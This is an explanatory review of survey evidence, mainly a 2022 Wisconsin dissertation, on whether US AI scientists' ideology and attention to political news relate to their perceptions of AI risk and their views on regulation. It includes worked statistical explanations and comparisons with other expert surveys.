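# Whether AI scientists' ideology and attention to political news predict their views on AI regulation

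## The survey evidence and the statistics needed to read it

AI scientists, the people who publish research on artificial intelligence, disagree about how much harm the technology may do and how governments should regulate it. Some social scientists have examined whether this disagreement is partly explained by how liberal or conservative AI scientists are on economic and social issues, and by how closely they follow news about government and international affairs. Among AI scientists in the United States, being more liberal and paying more attention to political news are each modestly associated with perceiving more risk from AI. The link to regulation is mostly inferred, because the main study connects ideology and news attention to opinions about regulation only through perceived risks and benefits.

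Bao (2022), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, studied whether AI scientists' ideology and attention to political news predict their views on regulation, for a doctorate in mass communications at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Little other work addresses the question as directly. Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) asked 213 US computer science professors who should regulate AI, and 37 percent preferred a federal agency, but that figure doesn't show how their preferences related to their politics. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers how governments should treat AI systems that can perceive and feel. They also ran exploratory regressions with political views among the predictors and reported them in a supplement. The median researcher put the chance that such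 systems already existed at 1 percent.

People ask about the politics of AI scientists because regulators take their advice. In 2025 twenty scholars, many of them AI scientists, wrote in the journal *Science* about how policymakers should use research, and warned that it is "far from inevitable" that evidence will inform policy (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, 2025). Stanford's AI institute, HAI, summarized their request as putting scientific understanding first in governing the most capable systems (*Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, 2025).

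AI scientists' advice on regulation invites suspicion because each side in a policy dispute tends to think that politics has shaped what the other side's experts believe. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) recommend scepticism toward anyone who assesses a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it. In *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, a national panel of US adults rated AI scientists below climate scientists and scientists in general on a composite score that includes unbiasedness, although worry about unintended consequences drove the difference. If ideology accounted for most of what AI scientists believe about risk, a legislator would have some reason to discount both their warnings and their reassurances, so the size of the association between ideology and belief matters as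 much as whether it exists.

### How the Wisconsin survey found its respondents

No register of AI scientists exists, so Bao defined them by their publications. The definition started from six branches of the field listed in a standard textbook: machine learning, natural language processing, computer vision, robotics, knowledge representation and automated reasoning. Bao collected search terms from the textbook and added others from an existing list of keywords common in AI journals. Because terms such as "Markov chain" or "automation" also appear in papers unrelated to AI, a paper counted only if its record also contained a core phrase such as "machine learning" or "computer vision". Bao checked the results by reading 25 random papers for each keyword.

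The search of Web of Science, a large index of scholarly publications, returned 405,131 papers from 2010 to 2020. Bao selected the corresponding authors (those whose email addresses appear on the papers) with US affiliations. Removing duplicates left 35,833 addresses, of which 6,178 bounced, leaving 29,655 people. They received an invitation and up to three reminders in March and April 2022, with no payment for a questionnaire of about 15 minutes. At least 80 percent of the questionnaire was completed by 2,352 people, a response rate of 8 percent. Bao excluded respondents from the arts and humanities and those who said their work had nothing to do with AI, and analysed the remaining 2,199.

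The survey closed about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so these scientists were judging AI before most of the public had used a chatbot of that kind. News about AI that spring included its use in the war in Ukraine.

A keyword search also finds people whom readers may not think of as AI scientists. Respondents could tick more than one field, and 48 percent ticked computer and information science, 28 percent engineering, 19 percent medical sciences, and 15 percent the social, behavioural and economic sciences. Four in five worked on machine learning, and 16 percent on the ethics and societal impacts of AI. The sample can therefore include medical researchers who train models to read scans as well as people who design new models. Dreksler and colleagues sampled a narrower group, inviting only researchers who had published at six leading machine learning and AI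 venues.

Of the Wisconsin respondents, 63 percent were university faculty, 16.5 percent industry scientists and engineers, 8 percent graduate students and 7 percent government scientists. A search of scholarly papers might miss people in companies, so O'Donovan and colleagues recruited authors from a preprint site popular with researchers in firms and the public sector. In their sample, 23 percent of respondents worked in industry or government, close to the Wisconsin share of 23.5 percent.

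Men made up 79 percent of the Wisconsin respondents, women 18 percent and non-binary people just under 1 percent. Sixty percent identified as white, 30 percent as Asian, 5 percent as Hispanic or Latino and 2 percent as Black. Bao found that these figures were all within about six percentage points of published data on US computer scientists. This offers only limited reassurance, since about half the sample came from outside computer science. The comparison data also contain nothing on ideology, so they cannot show whether the sample has a representative proportion of conservatives.

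### The scientists who never answered

Ninety-two percent of the scientists who received the invitation did not give a usable answer. If they differ from the rest in their politics or their worries about AI, the results describe only a self-selected minority. To look for signs of this, Bao compared people who answered the first invitation with those who answered only after one, two or three reminders. Someone who needs three reminders nearly did not answer, and so may resemble the people who never did. If early and late respondents are similar, those who never answered may be similar to them too.

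Bao found that respondents in the four waves were mostly similar, with no significant differences in age, gender, job title, or attention to political or science news. However, the last wave contained more engineers and fewer social scientists than the first, and people in the second wave had shorter careers than those in the first. Bao concluded that the sample had no overt self-selection bias.

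That conclusion goes slightly further than the comparison supports. Late respondents still opened the email, read a consent form that described a study of AI's "potential social impacts", and continued. People bored or irritated by that subject may have stopped there despite the reminders, and a comparison among those who continued can't detect them. The one clear trend was that responses came from more engineers and fewer social scientists as the reminders went on, which suggests that the people who never answered may include an even larger share of engineers. Bao also did not report the comparison for ideology, the trait that matters most here.

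Non-response most obviously distorts averages. With 8 percent of scientists answering, non-respondents count more than eleven times as much as respondents in the true average. An association between two traits can be more reliable, since it may hold among non-respondents even if their averages differ, but non-response can distort it too. Suppose that liberals tend to answer whatever they think of AI, while conservatives answer mainly when AI worries them. The conservatives in the sample would then be unusually worried, and the survey would understate the link between ideology and perceived risk. If strongly worried liberals and strongly unworried conservatives were the most likely to answer, the survey would overstate the link. Nobody knows which of these patterns, if either, is close to the truth.

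Other surveys of AI researchers also have low response rates and may be affected by self-selection. O'Donovan and colleagues, who rate the Wisconsin survey as more robust than some widely reported ones, invited 99,516 authors in 2024 and report a response rate of 7.6 percent. That figure counts everyone who began the survey, but only about 5 percent of those invited finished it. They assume some self-selection in their own results. Dreksler and colleagues tried harder to avoid it by revealing only that the survey concerned AI and offering a 50-dollar gift voucher, but their response rate was just 6.2 percent. Pew Research Center, which recruited US experts from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, states that its expert results represent only the people who responded. A response rate of 8 percent is therefore normal for this population, but self-selection could still bias the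 results.

### What it means for ideology to "predict" a view

In a regression, one trait predicts another if knowing the first improves a guess about the second. "Predicts" does not refer to the future here. The Wisconsin respondents reported their news habits, views of AI and ideology in a single sitting, and the analysis identifies which answers tend to occur together.

This example uses four invented scientists. Their ideology is scored from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative), and their perceived risk from 1 (harms not at all likely) to 7 (harms certain).

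| Scientist | Field | Ideology | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Social science | 1 | 6 |
| B | Social science | 3 | 5 |
| C | Engineering | 3 | 4 |
| D | Engineering | 5 | 3 |

A regression finds the straight line that comes closest to these points. Here, that line is predicted risk = 6.75 − 0.75 × ideology. Each step towards the conservative end goes with 0.75 points less perceived risk. The line passes through A and D and misses B and C by half a point each.

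The engineers in this example are also more conservative than the social scientists, so some of the apparent effect of ideology may be due to field. Controlling for field addresses this by comparing people within the same field. Between A and B, both social scientists, a difference of two steps in ideology goes with a drop of one point, and the same is true of the engineers C and D. Controlling for field therefore shrinks the coefficient from −0.75 to −0.5. The rest of the original coefficient reflects the difference between fields, since B and C have the same ideology but still differ by one point.

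Even the −0.5 does not show that conservatism makes anyone less worried. Some trait that nobody measured, such as the kind of employer, might influence both ideology and worry. A factor that influences both is called a confounder, and a control removes only the confounders that the researcher measured well. The influence may also run in the other direction. For example, a scientist who is already uneasy about AI may start to follow political news more closely.

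### How large is large?

Raw coefficients depend on the scales of the variables, so coefficients for ideology and age are hard to compare. Standardising puts them on a common scale by measuring every variable in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a respondent and the average. A standardised coefficient, written β, is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in a predictor while the other predictors stay fixed. For the four invented scientists, β for ideology is about −0.95 without the control and −0.63 with it.

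In Bao's model of perceived risk, the coefficients for the two kinds of ideology and for political news are between 0.07 and 0.16 in absolute value. In that sample, ideology has a standard deviation of 1 on a five-point scale, and perceived risk has a standard deviation of 1.1 on a seven-point scale. A β of 0.1 therefore means that two scientists who are one point apart in ideology but alike on the model's other variables differ on average by about a tenth of a point in perceived risk, which is too little to guess either one's politics from.

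Such small coefficients can still be statistically significant, meaning that they would rarely arise by chance if there were no true association. Significance depends on the number of respondents as well as the strength of the association. With about 2,200 people, a β of roughly 0.06 is enough to be significant at the 1% level. Bao used that threshold instead of the usual 5% because such a large sample makes trivial associations easy to detect. The stricter threshold reduces the risk of false positives, but an association that passes it can still be small.

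Variance explained, or R², is the share of the differences between respondents that all the predictors in a model account for together. It ranges from 0, when the model does no better than guessing the average for everyone, to 100 percent, when every prediction is exact. In the invented example, ideology alone explains 90 percent. Bao's full model of perceived risk, which includes demographics, ideology, other values, news attention, research field and collaboration, explains about 10 percent. The remaining 90 percent reflects whatever the questionnaire did not capture and noise in survey answers.

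The explained part is hard to divide between predictors that overlap. In the invented model, field accounts for 80 percent of it when entered first, and ideology adds only 20. If ideology is entered first, with the same data, it accounts for 90 percent and field adds only 10. Bao entered ideology and other values before news attention, and both before research field, so any overlap is credited to whichever was entered earlier.

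### Sorting people into classes

Regression treats perceived risk as a single scale. Latent class analysis instead looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. These groups are called latent classes because an algorithm infers them from the answers, not from respondents saying which group they belong to. Some respondents may think both the harms and the gains from AI likely, while others expect the harms and doubt the gains. The researcher chooses a number of groups, and the algorithm estimates the size of each group and its members' probability of giving each answer, so that these figures reproduce the real answers as closely as possible. It then places each respondent in the group that fits best. The researcher repeats this with different numbers of groups and keeps the version that fits well without needless groups.

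Bao, Krause and colleagues had used this method on 2,700 US adults in *Whose AI?*. Bao put the same questions about risks and benefits to the scientists, settled on five classes, and used them to link views of risks and benefits to opinions about regulation. The classes are useful summaries, but their sizes should not be taken too literally. The dissertation puts 21 percent of scientists in a sceptical class that expects high risks and low benefits. A 2025 journal article using the same survey responses puts the figure at 9.5 percent, according to O'Donovan and colleagues, who describe its method as latent profile analysis, a related method that works with numerical scores.

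Bao used odds ratios to link ideology to classes. Odds compare the number of people in one group with the number in another. For example, if 40 of 100 liberal scientists are sceptical and 60 are ambivalent (expecting high risks and high benefits), their odds of being sceptical rather than ambivalent are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. If 25 of 100 conservative scientists are sceptical and 75 are ambivalent, their odds are 25 to 75, or about 0.33. Dividing the conservatives' odds by the liberals' gives an odds ratio of 0.5. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that both groups had the same odds.

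Odds ratios usually make a difference look larger than the percentages do, especially when neither percentage is small. The odds ratio of 0.5 here does not mean "half as likely", because 25 percent is well over half of 40 percent. When the predictor is a scale, the odds ratio applies to each step, so it is multiplied by itself over several steps: an odds ratio of 0.8 per step of ideology becomes 0.64 over two steps and about 0.41 over the four steps from very liberal to very conservative.

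## What counts as a stance on AI regulation

Bao's attitude classes group scientists by what they expect AI to do. What the same scientists want done about it is a separate matter, and surveys tend to run together at least five opinions under the heading of regulation:

- Seeing risk: thinking that AI is likely to cause particular harms.
- Finding present rules insufficient: thinking that existing law and policy do too little about AI.
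- Preferring caution to speed: accepting slower progress in exchange for protection against unknown harms.
- Choosing who should make the rules: wanting Congress, an agency, scientists, companies or citizens to have a say.
- Trusting those who would make them: expecting those bodies to be competent and to act in the public interest.

People who think AI is dangerous don't necessarily want stricter law, so perceived risk alone doesn't reveal their other views on regulation. For example, an invented computer vision researcher whose work has improved face recognition is almost certain that AI will threaten personal liberties and give some people too much power, because she expects the police to use face recognition on protesters. She finds present rules insufficient, since few of them limit what the police may do. Yet she prefers speed to caution, because the same techniques detect tumours and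 she thinks that delay costs lives. She wants Congress to write the rules because voters elect it, but she doesn't trust it and expects a statute that burdens hospitals and exempts the police. If a pollster asked whether she wanted more regulation of AI, she could honestly answer yes or no.

A colleague might share all her fears and still think existing rules are sufficient, expecting the courts to strike down such surveillance as unconstitutional. The researcher is hard to classify because the harm she fears comes from government, so her perceived risk is a reason both to restrain government and to call on it to act. Her fears are also weak evidence of her politics, since a liberal who cares about civil liberties or a conservative who distrusts the state could share them.

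Bao asked scientists about risk, speed, whether present rules are enough, and who should have a say. The analyses of regulation in Bao's dissertation do not include trust in regulators.

### The eight risk and benefit items

To measure perceived risk and benefit, Bao asked the scientists how likely AI was to have each of ten consequences, on a scale from 1 (not at all likely) through 4 (somewhat likely) and 5 (likely) to 7 (certain). The media often mentioned these consequences, and Bao and colleagues had already asked US adults about the same ones in 2020. Bao used eight of the ten in the analysis of the scientists.

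| How likely is AI to… | Scientists, 2022 | US public, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| *Benefits* | | |
| strengthen the US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| improve individuals' health | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| increase national security | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| help fight terrorism threats | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| *Risks* | | |
| give some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| displace workers by automating their jobs | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| threaten personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
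| worsen societal inequalities | 4.5 | 4.3 |

Bao dropped the other two items, which asked whether AI would reduce bias in human decisions and whether it would change what it means to be human. Scientists' answers to these correlated with their answers to both the risk items and the benefit items, so neither item clearly belonged on one scale.

Scientists' and the public's ratings differed by at most 0.2 points on any risk, but scientists rated every benefit as more likely, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. The surveys were two years apart, so some of that difference may reflect changes in AI or in the news about it.

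These items measure how likely people think a consequence is, not how bad they think it would be. A scientist who is certain that AI will automate jobs may look forward to it. The list also omits accidents, AI systems escaping human control and human extinction, so a scientist who is very worried, but mainly about those, could score low on perceived risk. Half the benefits concern security, which Bao counts among the politically charged topics in AI, so the choice of items may account for some of the link between ideology and perceived benefit.

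### How the five classes answered on regulation

Before sorting the scientists into classes, Bao reduced the seven possible answers to three levels: unlikely (1 to 3), somewhat likely (4) and likely (5 to 7). Five classes emerged:

- Ambivalent (41 percent) scientists thought both the harms and the gains likely.
- Supportive (23 percent) scientists thought the gains likely and most of the harms much less so, although they gave moderate ratings to job losses and to some people gaining too much power.
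- Skeptical (21 percent) scientists thought the harms likely and doubted the gains, especially for security. They still gave moderate ratings to economic growth and better health.
- Ambiguous (9 percent) scientists gave middling answers to most items on both sides.
- Indifferent (6 percent) scientists gave low to middling answers throughout.

Bao then compared the classes on questions about regulation that were not used to form them. The figures are average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral, except in the last row, which gives the percentage answering yes.

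| | Ambivalent | Supportive | Skeptical | Ambiguous | Indifferent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulations for AI applications are sufficient | 2.19 | 2.60 | 1.87 | 2.38 | 2.47 | 2.24 |
| Existing regulations for AI research are sufficient | 2.70 | 2.96 | 2.40 | 2.82 | 2.80 | 2.71 |
| Advancing AI quickly matters more than protection from unknown risks | 2.29 | 2.70 | 1.83 | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.29 |
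| Regulation may significantly slow important science | 3.32 | 3.35 | 2.95 | 3.21 | 3.05 | 3.22 |
| Society is prepared for the effects of AI applications | 1.96 | 2.60 | 1.61 | 2.22 | 2.46 | 2.07 |
| Citizens should have a say in new regulations | 78% | 71% | 82% | 79% | 61% | 76% |

Skeptical and supportive scientists were furthest apart on whether the rules for AI applications are sufficient, averaging 1.87 and 2.60. The gap is about four-fifths of a standard deviation, which is large for this survey. But even the supportive scientists tended to disagree that the existing rules for applications were enough, and to reject putting speed ahead of protection. In 2022 the classes differed more in how strongly they held these views than in which side they took.

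Perceived risk alone does not explain what scientists think of regulation, because ambivalent and skeptical scientists rated the harms about equally likely but answered differently. The ambivalent scientists were less dissatisfied with the rules, less opposed to moving quickly and more inclined to think that regulation would slow science. They were also less concerned that AI would worsen racial discrimination, at 3.29 out of 5 against 3.89 for the skeptics. Expecting large gains seems to moderate the conclusions scientists draw from the same expected harms, although the two groups also differ in other ways, including their politics.

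The supportive scientists expected about the same gains as the ambivalent ones and nearly the same drawbacks from regulation (3.35 and 3.32), but the two groups differed by 0.41 points on whether the rules for applications were sufficient. So a scientist can believe that regulation slows research and still want more regulation. The ambivalent class, the largest of the five, leans towards this combination of views.

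Scientists who perceived more risk tended to be less satisfied with the rules for applications. The correlation between perceived risk and finding the rules sufficient was −0.33, so perceived risk explained about 11 percent of the variance. Perceived benefit explained less than 3 percent, with a correlation of 0.16. Inferring individual scientists' views on regulation from how much risk they perceive would therefore often give the wrong answer.

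A stance on regulation also depends on what the rules apply to. Every class was more satisfied with the rules for research than with those for applications, by about half a point on average. This may reflect self-interest, since the research rules bind the respondents themselves, or a considered view that most harm comes from how people use a technology. On average, respondents leaned towards agreeing (3.67) that a discovery is neither good nor bad in itself.

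Answers to a question about "existing regulations" also depend on when it is asked. According to figures Bao cites, AI-related proposals in US federal legislation rose from one in 2015 to 130 in 2021, while only 13 bills became law between 2016 and 2021. A scientist could find the rules insufficient in 2022 and sufficient after a new law passed, without any change in principles. Some respondents may also have known little about the existing rules.

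### Why the published version has different class sizes

Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published an article from this survey in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues report class sizes from the article that differ from those in the dissertation for both scientists and the public.

| Class | Scientists, dissertation | Scientists, article | Public, earlier analysis | Public, article |
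|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 41% | 40.9% | 29% | 21.2% |
| Supportive or positive | 23% | 20.6% | none | 4.4% |
| Skeptical or negative | 21% | 9.5% | 33% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | 9% | 28.8% | 8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | 6% | 0.2% | 7% | 3.1% |
| Tepid | none | none | 24% | none |

The change to latent profile analysis is part of the explanation. The dissertation's three levels combine "likely" and "certain", and using the full seven-point scores would move the boundaries between groups.

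The article probably also sorted scientists and the public in a single analysis. In the dissertation, Bao had compared separate analyses of the two groups, found it hard to keep the labels consistent, and suggested that future studies combine the samples. The article's indifferent class also suggests a combined analysis, because it holds 0.2 percent of scientists, or about five people, and an analysis of scientists alone would be unlikely to produce a class that small. In a combined analysis, the public's answers would help determine what counts as skeptical. Skeptical members of the public rated AI's benefits for the economy and health lower than skeptical scientists did, so many of those scientists would fall closer to the middle and count as ambiguous.

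The dissertation analysed 2,199 scientists, of whom roughly 460 were skeptics. O'Donovan and colleagues give the article's sample as 2,352, of whom roughly 220 were skeptics. The larger sample can't account for the difference, because adding respondents can't lower the number of skeptics.

Under either method, about two-fifths of scientists are ambivalent and a little over a fifth are supportive. The number of skeptics is much less certain, and so is any finding that depends on who belongs to that class. The averages on regulation, 1.87 and 2.60, are based on the dissertation's broader group of skeptics. The gap between skeptics and supporters might well be larger with the article's smaller group.

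### Who should have a say

In a second analysis, Bao examined who scientists thought should help make the rules. The scientists were asked to suppose that the United States was going to have new regulations for AI research and use, and to tick which of 13 groups should have a say in developing them. Someone who opposed any new regulation could still answer, so the ticks don't measure how much regulation a scientist wants. They also don't measure trust, because a scientist may want to include a group in order to keep an eye on it.

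University scientists came first, with 91 percent, a result that owes something to who was answering. Large technology companies (47 percent) and the White House (43 percent) came last. Latent class analysis again produced five groups:

| Should have a say | Inclusive (30%) | Industry-prioritized (21%) | Input agnostic (17%) | Government-prioritized (17%) | Experts and civic groups (15%) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
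| University scientists | 99% | 98% | 73% | 87% | 92% | 91% |
| Regulatory agencies | 99% | 88% | 48% | 77% | 70% | 79% |
| Citizens | 99% | 78% | 36% | 66% | 91% | 76% |
| Industry scientists | 98% | 96% | 50% | 57% | 52% | 75% |
| Digital rights groups | 98% | 74% | 19% | 43% | 89% | 67% |
| Congress | 99% | 27% | 19% | 94% | 49% | 61% |
| Law enforcement agencies | 89% | 52% | 17% | 47% | 9% | 49% |
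| Large technology companies | 88% | 56% | 18% | 31% | 3% | 47% |
| White House | 92% | 12% | 5% | 63% | 16% | 43% |

The remaining four groups were AI-related non-profits (72 percent overall), end users (68), intergovernmental bodies (57) and the courts (52).

Some of Bao's labels could mislead. Only 56 percent of the "industry-prioritized" scientists would give large technology companies a say, a smaller share than in the inclusive class. They stand out because most would leave out politicians. While 88 percent would include regulatory agencies, only 27 percent would include Congress. They could as easily be called technocrats. The "input agnostic" scientists selected few options of any kind, which might mean that they want a small group of experts to decide, that they want no new rules, or that they lost patience with a long list.

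Bao then estimated which traits were associated with membership of each other class rather than the inclusive class, holding the other traits in the model fixed. The main results below are converted to odds ratios for one step up each scale. A dash marks a result that was not significant at the 5 percent level.

| Trait | Industry-prioritized | Input agnostic | Government-prioritized | Experts and civic groups |
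|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk (7-point scale) | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1.58 |
| Perceived benefit (7-point scale) | – | – | – | 0.55 |
| Finding rules for applications sufficient | – | 1.84 | – | – |
| Thinking it useful to divide sciences into hard and soft | 1.25 | 1.49 | 1.27 | – |
| Deference to scientific authority | – | 1.36 | – | 0.80 |
| Reading about AI's ethics and social effects | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | – |

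Perceived risk is the only one of these traits that distinguishes all four other classes from the inclusive one. If two scientists are alike except that one scores two points higher on perceived risk, the more worried one has about a third of the other's odds of being input agnostic rather than inclusive (0.56 × 0.56 is 0.31). The more worried scientist also has two and a half times the other's odds of being in the class for experts and civic groups rather than the inclusive class. Members of the experts and civic groups class would shut out the police and nearly all technology companies. Greater perceived risk seems to go with wanting citizens involved and, beyond a certain point, with wanting powerful organisations kept out.

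Only the input agnostic scientists differed from the inclusive ones in whether they found present rules sufficient. The industry-prioritized, government-prioritized and civic classes disagree sharply about Congress and technology companies, but none differed detectably from the inclusive class on sufficiency after the model controlled for the other traits. Knowing that a scientist finds the rules too weak is therefore little help in predicting who that scientist thinks should strengthen them.

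The results for reading are weaker than the others. At the 1 percent threshold used in Bao's first analysis, reading distinguishes only the input agnostic class from the inclusive one. Bao takes the result as support for exposing AI researchers to social science, but scientists who already want citizens involved may choose to read more about AI's social effects. Older scientists had lower odds of being in any of the three classes that perceived less risk, and men had less than half the odds of other scientists of being industry-prioritized rather than inclusive. Research field made no significant difference.

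Bao also ran the model with citing social science in place of reading it. The column labels in that version appear to be in the wrong order. For instance, the coefficients printed for input agnostic scientists nearly match those for the class for experts and civic groups in the reading version. The reading version is the one that agrees with Bao's description of the results. Citing was not significant in any column, so the apparent mix-up doesn't affect that finding.

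### The variables missing from the model

Bao used ideology and attention to political news to predict perceived risk but left both out of the model of who should have a say. The dissertation therefore contains no estimate of how either relates directly to views of regulation.

Among the attitude classes, the skeptical scientists were both the most liberal and the least satisfied with existing rules, which hints at a link between ideology and views on regulation. But these are group averages. Within each class, liberals and conservatives might hold identical views about regulation, or might differ more than the classes do.

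Someone with the existing survey data could produce the missing estimate by using ideology and news attention to predict each answer on regulation, first without perceived risk in the model and then with it. The first model would give the whole association, and the second would show how much of it remains among scientists who see the same risk. No later paper from these data appears to have done this. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the 2025 article relates ideology, deference and news consumption to perceptions of risk and benefit, as the dissertation did.

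The closest direct test that Bao cites is a 2016 study of nanotechnology scientists, in which Su and colleagues found that support for regulation did not vary across the political spectrum. A link between ideology and perceived risk may therefore not carry over to regulation, although AI affects policing and elections in ways that nanotechnology does not.

### What other surveys of AI experts asked

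Surveys of other groups of AI experts also find optimism about AI alongside a wish for rules. In Pew's 2025 report, which covers 1,013 US experts, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues found that 76 percent of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of US adults. Yet *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pasquini, McClain and colleagues, 2025) reports that both groups "worry about too little regulation". The two groups differ less in this worry than in what they expect from AI. However, the worry reflects both how much regulation people want and how much they expect from government, so someone who wanted only modest rules but expected none would share it.

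O'Donovan and colleagues asked about more specific rules in their 2024 worldwide survey. Only 9 percent of AI researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. More than 65 percent wanted to limit companies' use of publicly available text and images for training, either by requiring the creator's permission or by letting creators opt out. Questions about specific rules are easier to interpret than a general question about sufficiency, because each describes a rule that a legislature could pass.

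The same survey suggests that a preference for speed should not be treated as a lack of worry. Researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable were much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, at 5 percent against 1 percent of those who did not think it inevitable. Since 5 percent is a small minority, these may not be the same people who wanted speed, but both views were more common in this group. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to write down their single greatest worry, 4 percent wrote about regulation. Some of them feared too much regulation and others too little, so a count of people "worried about regulation" would combine opposite opinions.

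Axios's 2023 survey of computer science professors is similarly ambiguous. One in six said that AI shouldn't or can't be regulated. That answer covers both professors who think regulation would be harmful and those who would welcome it but think it's impossible.

Axios also reported a single preferred regulator for each professor, which makes opinion look more divided than it does in the Wisconsin survey. Besides the 37 percent who chose a federal agency, 22 percent chose a global organisation or treaty, 16 percent Congress, 4 percent the White House and 3 percent the private sector. In Syracuse University's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI*, the survey's co-sponsors added the two largest figures to report a majority for one or the other. In the Wisconsin survey, 61 percent of scientists would give Congress a say, and 47 percent would give large technology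 companies one. The surveys were a year apart and reached different people, but much of the contrast must come from the questions, since many scientists who want Congress to be consulted would not put it in charge.

Only 9 percent of the professors trusted Joe Biden to deal with AI, more than trusted any other individual, so support for federal regulation is unlikely to have rested on trust in the president at the time. Zhang and colleagues had earlier asked machine learning researchers which institutions they trusted to develop AI in the public interest. According to Bao, the researchers trusted scientific associations and international institutions more than the public did, and trusted the military less. Most of them also thought that machine learning institutions should review research for possible harms before publication. A researcher could support such reviews and still oppose legislation,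 because the reviewers would be colleagues.

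## Economic and social ideology

Near the end of the questionnaire, Bao asked the scientists to place themselves on a scale from 1 (very liberal) through 3 (moderate) to 5 (very conservative), separately for economic and social issues. Above the two questions, Bao noted that "liberal" and "conservative" mean different things to different people and asked the scientists to choose the closest answer.

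The scientists averaged 2.6 on economic issues and 2.2 on social issues, so they lean liberal on both. Bao does not report how many people gave each answer, but both scales have a standard deviation of about 1. A scientist who is very conservative on social issues is almost three standard deviations from the average, so the sample probably included few such scientists. The survey can mostly detect differences between strong liberals, milder liberals and moderates.

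The two scales had a correlation of 0.51, so economic ideology accounts for about a quarter of the variance in social ideology (0.51 squared is 0.26). Bao considered that too weak to justify combining them. Averaging the scales would also have given a libertarian who scores 5 on economic issues and 1 on social issues a 3, the same as someone moderate on both. With both scales in a regression, the difference between someone conservative on both and someone liberal on both is the sum of the two effects.

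### What the two scales do not measure

Bao did not ask about party affiliation. A scientist can be conservative and refuse to vote Republican, and many people who work on AI in the United States cannot vote there. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed students on an online computing degree at Georgia Tech, where more than a third of students were neither US citizens nor permanent residents (*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, 2023). The Wisconsin questionnaire did not ask about nationality, so nobody can check whether scientists who grew up abroad read the scale as Americans do. In much of Europe, for example, "liberal" often suggests support for free markets.

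Ideology also differs from the cultural values that some researchers use to explain attitudes to technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured two of these values, individualism and egalitarianism, separately from political orientation. Individualists think that people should secure their own well-being without help or interference from society. Egalitarians want more equality between groups that differ in race, gender, wealth or political power. In their sample of the US public, individualists were more supportive of the use of AI and conservatives were less supportive, even though individualism might seem similar to economic conservatism.

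Deference to scientific authority is the belief that scientists know best what is good for the public. Liberals tend to defer more in surveys of the public, according to Bao, but deference and ideology were not significantly related among the AI scientists. More deferential scientists perceived less risk (β = −0.09) and more benefit (β = 0.09) from AI, as conservatives did, so greater deference can't explain why liberal scientists worry more about AI.

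Bao asked respondents how important religion was in their lives but left their answers out of the regressions, so the coefficient for social ideology may partly reflect religious belief.

### How far ideology shifts perceived risk and benefit

More conservative scientists perceived less risk and more benefit from AI. The table gives the standardised coefficient (β) and the change in points on the seven-point scale for each step towards the conservative end. All four coefficients are statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

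| | Risk, β | Risk, points per step | Benefit, β | Benefit, points per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic conservatism | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Social conservatism | −0.11 | −0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Social ideology appears to matter more than economic ideology for perceived risk, but a difference of 0.05 between their coefficients could easily be due to chance. Each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.03.

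Suppose that two scientists are alike on every other trait in the model, but one is very liberal on both scales and the other very conservative on both. They are four steps apart on each scale. The expected difference in perceived risk is 4 × 0.07 + 4 × 0.12, or 0.76 points. For perceived benefit it is 4 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.10, or 0.80 points. Starting from the sample averages (4.8 for risk and 5.0 for benefit), the coefficients imply the following scores for scientists who are average in other respects:

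| Position on both scales | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Liberal | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Moderate | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Conservative | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Very conservative | 4.3 | 5.5 |

Even the very conservative scientist rates the harms above 4, or more than "somewhat likely". Ideology has a clearer effect on the gap between the harm and gain ratings. The very liberal scientist rates the harms as slightly more likely than the gains, while the very conservative one rates the gains as more likely by over a point. The last row is the least reliable because it extends a line fitted mostly to liberals and moderates.

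Individual scientists also typically differ from these predictions by about a point in either direction. If that variation is roughly bell-shaped, the very conservative scientist would perceive more risk than the very liberal one in about three out of ten pairs. With an ordinary liberal and an ordinary conservative, who are two steps apart on each scale, the conservative would perceive more risk in about four out of ten pairs. A legislator who knew only two witnesses' politics would therefore often be wrong about which one was more worried.

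### Ideology and the attitude classes

Ideology also helps predict which attitude class a scientist belongs to. Each step towards conservatism on economic issues multiplies the odds of being skeptical rather than ambivalent by 0.75, and each step on social issues multiplies them by 0.72. A step on both scales multiplies them by 0.54. If 40 of every 100 scientists in a group were skeptical and the other 60 ambivalent, a group one step more conservative on both scales would have about 26 skeptics in every 100.

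These ratios compare two classes that both expect the harms but differ over the gains. Among scientists who expect harm, the more conservative ones are more likely to expect gains as well. The ratios are therefore not further evidence that liberals see more danger in AI.

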